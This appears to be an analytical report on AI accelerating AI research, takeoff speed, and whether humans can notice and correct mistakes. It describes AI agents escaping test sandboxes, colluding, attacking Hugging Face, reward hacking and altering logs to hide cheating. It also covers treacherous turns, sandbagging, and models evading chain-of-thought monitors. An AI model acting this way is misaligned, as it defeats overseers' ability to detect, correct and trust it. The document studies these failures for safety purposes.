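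METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means that without AI, Anthropic's progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 2 times, so AI makes it roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The uncertainty is large. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same 80% would mean that AI had added only about a quarter of the old rate. AI was also less important at the beginning, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that hiring, new data and a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration started but not how long it has lasted.

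So far, AI has worked mostly as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own. So a large acceleration came before full automation, as the gradual view predicts. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report.

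Anthropic's employees describe a far bigger effect. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, the gain for the company as a whole could still be modest. If a twelvefold productivity gain had the same effect as twelve times as many researchers, and λ were 0.28, total research output would only double. Researchers also have to share computers for their experiments and wait for training runs to finish, however quickly they write code.

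The article also reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each helped to build the next, the generation time would now be a month or two. But developers can work on several models at once, and the dates don't show that each model contributed much to its successor, so the true generation time may be much longer.

### How far to trust the figures

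The public can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that a full account of what is causing the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement of data that METR had to get from Anthropic.

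The headline number also depends on the method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other defensible choices. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Infobae notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also distort the comparison.

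The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers the kinds of task that are easiest to train for. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these tasks with "messy" ones, whose goals are harder to define. AI research includes a lot of messy work, such as deciding which question to study or whether a surprising result is real. If AI improves quickly at writing code but slowly at making these decisions, they will take up a growing share of research time.

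Even with these reservations, there is fairly good evidence that progress has accelerated, but weaker evidence that it has exactly doubled. McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The 80% figure is the weakest part because it is a guess about causes, based mostly on evidence outsiders can't see.

### Earlier findings that the study overtakes

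Several estimates from before November 2026 are now too low or out of date. The best-known evidence against any acceleration was METR's trial in early 2025, in which AI tools made software developers 19% slower. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial but reported in February that the new data were unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than it had a year earlier. The 2025 result applies to older tools, so it is not a reliable estimate of how current models affect developers' speed.

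In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argued in spring 2026 that AI probably wasn't helping researchers enough to explain the leap in capability of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd doubted the figure because METR had found that engineers greatly overestimate their gains. Todd may have been right about Mythos, since METR also thinks that non-AI causes mattered early on, but his argument doesn't describe the period since then. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's own staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

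The study also affects how to read Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor matters because Anthropic has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version of the report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

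The older finding that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them still holds. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier studies, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

### Whether the loop is strong enough to explode

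The pace of progress can double even when r is below 1. In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, r is 0.5. While people do the research, A grows half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number of researchers. When AI takes over, research labour depends on both A and computing power, and A eventually grows as fast as computing power. If computing power then grows at the rate the human workforce used to, progress becomes exactly twice as fast as before and stays at that rate, without an explosion. If companies stopped adding computers, A would grow roughly as the square of time instead of exponentially.

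This example shows why growing computing power complicates the evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration, but training compute was still growing. A loop too weak to sustain itself could produce rapid progress for as long as companies kept building data centres, and progress would slow when money, electricity or chips ran short. If r is above 1, by contrast, progress could keep accelerating with the computers that already exist. METR's study doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

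In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discussed a paper that models the same distinction, and asked whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak for that. His estimate is compatible with METR's later finding, because AI could double the pace of research, as METR thinks, even if each further improvement in AI adds too little to keep the acceleration going.

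Naam's estimate is less reassuring if the loop is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, a fivefold shortfall would disappear in a little over two years and a tenfold one in a little over three. The shortfall could last much longer if AI has already taken over the easy parts of research and the rest is hard to automate. The recent trend suggests that the loop is getting stronger. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Todd is projecting how much of the work AI will do, and each discovery could still be harder than the last even if AI did nearly all the research.

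METR looked for obstacles that might slow progress over the next twelve months, such as shortages of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments, and found no evidence of serious ones. This counts against an imminent stall, though METR said it was not confident in the result and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study. A year is also a short horizon for this question, because a loop with r at 0.5 would slow down only gradually, and might not slow down at all in that time if computing power kept growing.

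Data may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Ord notes that performance may level off where no such check exists, and that even unlimited computing power might not solve the problem. AI might invent better ways to learn from vague or delayed feedback, which would remove the obstacle. But METR measured a doubling mostly on tasks that already have reliable scores, so its study provides little evidence about how AI would perform on tasks without them.

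On this evidence, AI is already helping to improve AI, and the effect has probably become strong enough to matter. That isn't enough to predict an explosion in 2027, nor is the fact that progress at Anthropic has only doubled enough to rule one out. The most useful missing numbers are how much research speed changes with each further gain in AI capability, and the shortest time a company needs to turn one model's discoveries into a better model.

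### Fast progress in AI and slower change in the world

Even if capability did rise very quickly, the rest of the world might change much more slowly, partly because a measure of capability can shoot up without a comparable change in what AI can do. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake. As the system approaches perfect reliability on some kind of task, this time goes to infinity, even though its success rate only rises to 100%. The system may still be unable to learn from experience or do other kinds of tasks. Similarly, AI that needs a thousandth of the computing power to do the same work is cheaper to run and can run in many more copies, but it isn't a thousand times as intelligent.

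Physical work causes further delay. Suppose a new kind of battery takes ten years to develop, of which four go into design and analysis and six into making prototypes, testing how they age and building a factory. AI that did the design and analysis a hundred times faster would cut the total to just over six years, making development about 1.7 times as fast. Doing them a million times faster would hardly improve on that. AI could probably shorten the other six years somewhat, by replacing some tests with simulations or running robots day and night, but prototypes would still need time to age and concrete to set.

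A company can also have much better AI than anyone outside it. The public can't use the models that raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders who judge by released products see a slower trend than the company's researchers do. Once a model is released, customers need time to test it and reorganise their work around it, and in fields such as medicine they may need a regulator's permission. These delays could make a sudden takeoff inside a laboratory look gradual everywhere else, at least for a while. They would give people more time to prepare for some dangers, such as new weapons that someone has to manufacture, but wouldn't protect anyone from a system that could do serious harm through computer networks alone.

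## Time to notice and correct mistakes

Extra time helps only if people use it. The main argument for the gradual scenario is that people would use it, because researchers could study systems similar to the dangerous ones and the rest of society would have a reason to support the researchers.

### What researchers and societies could do with more years

Nobody knows what form very advanced AI will take, so today's safety work may not apply to the systems that eventually need it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this problem nearsightedness. In a slow takeoff, researchers would have a period in which they understood the threat much better and could choose what to work on accordingly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the researchers' work "several times more valuable".

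Their second reason, which they think may matter more, is that many more people would take the problem seriously. Because the danger would look imminent, public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then be hundreds of times what people had done before. Extra researchers can't fully replace extra years, since some experiments make sense only after an earlier one has finished. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect the amount of good work to outweigh this, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for work that has to be done in sequence.

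These figures are guesses, and hundreds of times more work would not make success hundreds of times more likely. In the comments on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay, a reader asked whether the argument depends on how hard alignment is. The reply was that nobody has robust arguments about the difficulty, so it makes sense to consider a wide range of possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment needs between 1 and 1,000,000 units of work, and that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range. Ten units would then have a one in six chance (17%) of being enough. If a slow takeoff brought 300 times as much work and made each unit three times as valuable, the total would be equivalent to 9,000 units. This 900-fold increase would raise the chance of success to 66%, about four times as high.

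The same example helps explain why Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour a slow takeoff but advise safety researchers to focus on a fast one for now. One more unit of work raises the probability of success by 0.7 percentage points if there are only ten others, but makes almost no difference if there are 9,000.

### Whether the defence arrives before the danger

Safety work also has to be ready in time. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes AI capabilities that create risks from those that reduce them. For example, AI might help someone design a dangerous virus, but it might also help run a screening system that stops laboratories from making one. When AI improves quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a short time, so a delay of a few months could change which of the two arrives first.

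Suppose a defence takes three months to build once the danger has appeared. That is 2.5% of a ten-year transition, so the AI will have changed little by the time the defence is ready. In a six-month transition, three months is half of the takeoff, and the defence may be designed for a kind of system that no longer matters.

Acceleration could also help safety research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that if companies automate safety research early enough relative to capabilities research, safety techniques might keep up with increasingly complex systems. But companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate capabilities research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect markets to develop the most obviously profitable applications quickly, and think deliberate effort could bring some neglected ones forward by many months or even years. Without that effort, some useful defences could arrive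 years late, which might be tolerable in a gradual takeoff but not in a sudden one.

Speeding up the defences can also reduce the time available to notice and correct mistakes, because tools that automate one kind of research may help to automate others. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) suggest weighing any time lost this way against the benefit of having the tools earlier.

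Slow progress also includes unplanned pauses. According to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, companies now have to wait for new chips, or for the money to buy more of them. They can also estimate a rival's computing power, and so rule out that it is secretly racing ahead. Very rapid software progress would weaken both restraints, and developers who believed they had to rush or fall behind would become less careful.

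Fast progress may also leave out the intermediate systems that people would learn from. Suppose a company releases five models in turn, each twice as capable as the last. Users and outside researchers can study four of them before the fifth is released. If the company instead makes all five improvements internally and releases only the final model, outsiders have nothing to study until then. The company's engineers will have seen the earlier versions, but perhaps for only a few days each.

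### How many rounds of correction fit into a takeoff

Suppose developers need six months to find a failure, fix it and test the fix. A ten-year transition allows twenty such cycles, one after another, while a six-month transition allows only one, so developers would have no time to try again if the fix failed.

The six months is only an assumption, and AI may shorten the cycle as well as the takeoff. METR (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of AI progress compressed into months once AI automates the research. If correction sped up by the same factor, the sudden scenario would allow as many cycles as the gradual one, though twenty cycles in six months would leave about nine days for each. Anthropic has reported encouraging results from using Claude to research fixes for alignment failures, although the failures were narrower than those in its real products.

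Some parts of the cycle are hard to speed up. A fault that appears once in a million uses may take many uses to find. Developers need to see how a fix performs in situations they didn't think of, and someone has to decide whether to withdraw a profitable product. If AI reduced finding and fixing to four days but testing still took two months, each cycle would last about 65 days. The six-month transition would allow two complete cycles, and the ten-year transition would allow 56. Faster research would help in both scenarios, but the gap between them would remain large unless testing also became much faster.

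How quickly people can correct mistakes relative to the speed of AI progress matters more than either speed alone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this as a gap between what AI can do and what people and institutions can control, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap is not necessarily dangerous if existing safeguards have a large margin. A slow takeoff could also be unsafe if control was already inadequate when it began.

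Developers may also start on the next model before they have corrected the last one. Anthropic's recent unreleased models reportedly finished training a month or two apart. If a company working at that pace needed six months to learn whether its first fix had worked, it would finish several more models in the meantime.

### Why people might not learn from warnings

A gradual takeoff should produce warning incidents, meaning harmful or alarming AI failures that are small enough to recover from and learn from. One objection is that people will ignore them. An incident usually has a reassuring explanation, such as an unusual test or a careless contractor, and a company that stops work in response bears the cost of the delay. Repeated failures could also come to seem normal.

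A gradual takeoff gives people several chances to notice and correct mistakes. If each incident has a 20% chance of prompting a lasting change, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten incidents will do so. This assumes that ignoring one warning doesn't make people more likely to ignore the next. If every ignored warning halves the chance that the next one works, the chance over all ten is only 35%. Repeated warnings still help in this case, but most of the benefit comes from the first two or three, so how people respond to early incidents matters a great deal.

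Even if people respond, a fix that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one. A rule against one kind of cheating doesn't help once a model is clever enough to find another. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that AI may change so quickly that some safety work stops being useful before it produces results. Their example is older machine translation tools, which deep learning made obsolete. They suggest working on the near future, which is easier to predict, or on things useful for many kinds of system, such as good datasets.

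Gradual progress reduces the risk that a fix will fail on a stronger model, because each fix has to carry over only to a slightly stronger one. If it does fail, the failure will probably be small enough to recover from. This argument is weaker if models become dangerous only above some threshold of capability. Developers may learn little about a model that can escape their control by studying one that can't, even if the difference in capability is small.

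The hardest case would be an AI that has the wrong goals but cooperates until its developers can't stop it, because it understands that they will retrain it if they notice. Writers on AI safety often call this a treacherous turn. Years of good behaviour would then be poor evidence that an AI has the right goals, because an AI that was pretending would behave the same way as one that wasn't.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of good goals when the AI is better at pretending. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding bad goals. If a model with bad goals would pass every test, the probability is still 10% after twenty passes. If it would give itself away in one test out of ten, a single pass lowers the probability to about 9%, and twenty passes lower it to just over 1%. Less capable systems should give themselves away more often, so developers in a gradual takeoff might see clumsy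 deception before they had to deal with skilful deception. They would then have to respond carefully, because retraining a model every time they caught it might make it honest, or might only make it harder to catch.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 partly tests these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long tasks by themselves, reached the internet, communicated with one another without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the investigators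 identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", but there had been earlier warnings. An agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

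In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the route it knew about, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access and their means of communication. The people running the repair hadn't understood that agents were cooperating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. They fixed a security fault, but the models were still just as inclined to get around restrictions.

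OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, a week after the attack on Hugging Face and ten weeks after the first message. Ten weeks is more than a third of a six-month takeoff. The company published its diagnosis on 26 August, three and a half months after the first message, and was still working on the fixes. Six months is therefore a reasonable assumption for how long it takes to find a failure of this kind, fix it and test the fix, at least without much more help from AI.

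Some causes were easy to correct. OpenAI already had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software.

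The models' tendency to cheat will be harder to correct. Developers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way they didn't intend. OpenAI describes an example from about ten years ago, in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Researchers have therefore had a decade to study the problem in weak and harmless systems. According to Forlini, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. Yet in one of the training runs that led to the model behind the July attack, cheating became more common and more complex, and training sometimes rewarded it. The earlier examples helped OpenAI recognise the behaviour, but it still has no general solution.

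### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, Forlini reported in August (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the training or test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a similar rule had applied in June, the alarm on the 27th might have ended the test two weeks before the attack.

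OpenAI has also expanded its use of scoring systems that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken or impossible, and for asking for help or stopping safely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes additional training to make models more honest about their actions and limitations. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new, more secure systems, while many other projects stayed on hold. This matches Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's recommendation to put risk-reducing work first.

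Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside test environment was set up wrongly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. In all these cases, the testers had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

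Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. OODA Loop reports that most of the training had resumed by the time the company disclosed this, but some high-risk training remained paused until staff could review it or improve its monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says the company wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure. Anthropic also called for a way to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry.

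Not every change was a response to these incidents. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Gizmodo notes that this began in early April, around the time the company decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic was responding to what its model could do, months before it disclosed any break-ins.

Pauses like these are easier to make when progress is slow. Two weeks is about 0.4% of a ten-year transition and almost 8% of a six-month one. In a fast takeoff, a rival that kept going might gain a lead that the paused company could never close, so fewer companies would be willing to stop. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause, after OpenAI. Both companies accepted some delay though no agreement required it, but most of the pauses were short and partial.

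The incidents also drew scrutiny from outside the industry. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, other states had asked it to preserve documents, and METR and Redwood had studied about 1,300 records of agents' activity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to draw this kind of attention, but these examples are not evidence that safety work has grown anywhere near a hundredfold.

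### What happened again in the autumn

On 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident, OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest planned training run, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to a different cause, agents' probing of US government websites over the summer.

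Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions during testing. The warning came before customers had the model, and the company gave up a planned product in response. This is evidence against the view that companies always ignore warnings when responding is expensive.

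OpenAI seems to have become much better at noticing when its agents misbehave. According to the Press Trust of India, it took five days to go from an agent's escape in September to a broad pause, compared with the ten weeks it took in the summer to connect its agents' behaviour to an attack. The comparison is rough, because the September incident was much smaller and staff were already looking for this behaviour. But the behaviour had returned after two months of new safeguards and extra training. Better monitoring can limit the damage from a model that exceeds its instructions without correcting its tendency to do so.

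Anthropic has found the same problem difficult. In a later assessment, it says that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including one in which the model has no permitted way to succeed. It also says that as models advance, monitoring them and reducing reward hacking become harder. If that is right, each cycle of correction will take more work than the last, so a gradual takeoff will need to provide both more cycles and more time for each successive one.

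Shelving GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's next public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by only weeks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the newer model is less inclined to exceed its limits or OpenAI is just better at containing it.

The July incident was unusually easy to learn from because the agents left so much evidence. They altered records of their actions to hide their cheating, but they also described what they were doing in their written reasoning, which METR and Redwood could read afterwards. In a gradual takeoff, developers could hope to see clumsy deception like this first. But if later models get even better than GPT-6.2 Astra at evading monitors that read this reasoning, a similar incident could take longer to notice, and investigators would have less evidence to explain it.

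## Whether people can still understand the systems

Investigators can study an AI's written reasoning after an incident, but people also need to understand an AI before it acts. They need to know what its work does and why the AI did it that way in order to approve, correct or refuse it. Without that knowledge, their approval is a formality, no matter how many years they have to decide.

People can understand an AI system in at least three ways:

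- They can understand its internal workings, meaning the computation that turns an input into an output. Training sets the billions of numbers that control this computation, so no engineer has ever written down what they mean.
- They can read its stated reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, but it may leave out whatever actually produced the answer.
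- They can understand the consequences of its actions. An engineer can test a program without knowing how a model came up with it, though some consequences take years to appear.

People can read a model's written reasoning and still not understand why it acted as it did. In simulated hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its written reasoning and then went beyond them, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The reasoning didn't show readers why the model exceeded those limits.

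People may also rely on an AI's stated reasoning instead of better evidence. When an AI agent submits code for review, it attaches an account of what the code does. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who warn that reviewers tend to accept this account and so judge the code less independently. Agents also write some of the tests, so if they share a blind spot, the tests could miss the errors it causes.

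### Conitzer's three levels

How much people could understand after an intelligence explosion depends on what it produced. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalls a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The members' suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, thinks the suggestions differed so much because the members were imagining different outcomes. The process might simply fizzle out. If it didn't, he sees three levels of what it might produce:

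1. A stronger version of today's AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but affects the physical world only through connections that already exist. People could go on judging its work much as they do now.
2. AI that acts in the physical world by itself but reasons in terms people can follow. It might run robot factories and build new ones. People could still object to a plan, provided they heard about it in time.
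3. AI whose concepts are beyond people. Even if it wanted to know what people thought of its decisions, they couldn't understand enough to give a useful answer.

Conitzer compares the third level to asking a dog whether you should move to Japan or to Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it would rather have dinner or go to the park, but that doesn't help with the decision. Even after the move, the dog has little idea what has happened, let alone what the alternative was.

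Conitzer is not convinced by some people's argument that the third level is impossible because human intelligence is universal and people can eventually understand anything, if slowly. An alien with no feel for Newtonian mechanics might correctly predict the result of every experiment and still never think of the wheel, and people may already be in that position with quantum physics. He doesn't see how anyone could show that the second level is likely and the third is not.

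Human approval could become meaningless well before the third level. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever overrule an opaque program that labelled someone "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to simple software on a familiar question, a company's staff would find it much harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its more capable successor is safe.

### Whether slower progress helps

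The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine which level it reaches. A gradual takeoff could end at the third level, and a sudden one could stop at the first. If people can never understand some concepts, slow progress only delays the point at which they can no longer understand the systems.

If people can understand anything given enough time, the speed of the transition matters a great deal. Suppose that judging an AI's plans requires 100 new concepts, and that specialists need a month to master each one. Working on five at a time, they would need twenty months, which is a sixth of a ten-year transition but more than three times the length of a six-month one.

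This example assumes that what people learn about one generation of AI still applies to the next. A new architecture or training method could make much of that knowledge obsolete, and developers will be tempted to adopt any method that makes their models more capable. The last two years are a partial test, because progress has been fast but far slower than in a sudden takeoff, and researchers have had months to compare each major model with the one before.

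### What written reasoning reveals

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Later that year, OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it flags by the share of acceptable behaviour it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets both right 90% of the time scores 81%, and one that flags everything scores zero.

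A model's written reasoning can be readable but incomplete. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

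These percentages may make the reasoning look worse than it was. In a reply published in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. But an omission can matter even when the rest of the explanation is accurate, because a safety monitor often needs the omitted fact.

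A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning is a bigger problem, because it could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. In March 2026, models seemed far from being able to do this. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether a model can follow an instruction about its reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most of the models tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but used the word, wrote that it had done so, and then used it four more times.

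Six months later, GPT-6 Astra obeyed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was about a thousand tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At the same length, two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, obeyed in 16.1% and 1.7% of cases, according to Financial Express. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. It can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

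Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that behaves better but is harder to monitor might be safer overall. But the evidence that it behaves better comes partly from monitoring it, so that evidence becomes less reliable as the model becomes harder to monitor.

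One cause of the decline seems to be a change in the models' architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI changed its models so that they can think for longer before writing each token, which means they write down less of their thinking. AISI measured how difficult a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model tested. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow and take the technique further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning.

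Researchers also don't fully know what keeps reasoning readable. In the March study, a common form of reinforcement learning cut models' control over their reasoning by more than a factor of ten. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a November study also from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning can increase that control, as can training on text that other models wrote. Both results may hold if the effect depends on the kind of training, but a developer who relied on the first would have been too optimistic. The November study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although its measures are imperfect.

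Giving the monitor more text doesn't always help, either. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when given the actions alone and 51% when also given the full reasoning, Exame reports. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation for the difference, and in other tests including the reasoning helped. Plausible excuses in the reasoning may have misled the monitor, much as an agent's account of its code misleads human reviewers.

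*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which AISI published in May, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight would change, and warned that its foundations were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Companies are hard to compare because they don't report the same things. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate the faithfulness of written reasoning in different ways, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework reports don't cover it systematically.

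### Looking inside the models

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings directly, which would make its written reasoning less important. Some of this work is already in use. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system whose first layer consists of activation probes. A probe is a simple detector that researchers fit to a model's internal activity, for example by comparing activity during honest and dishonest answers, and it can work even if the model writes nothing.

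However, a probe finds only the pattern that researchers trained it to find, and it doesn't explain how the model reached a decision. It may also stop working if further training changes how the model represents the relevant idea. Probes are progress in detecting some kinds of misbehaviour, but they are far from giving researchers a readable account of the system's goals.

Monitoring of actions has improved more clearly. OpenAI's system flagged the September escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a model's actions show only what it did in one situation, and developers also want to know what it would do in others. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible situation, and that test environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial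 to the next. In one test that Exame describes, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in samples of real coding work.

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave better. OpenAI found that models that reasoned a lot about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is reassuring about those models, but it was a surprise, which suggests that developers can't yet predict from tests how a model will behave in real use.

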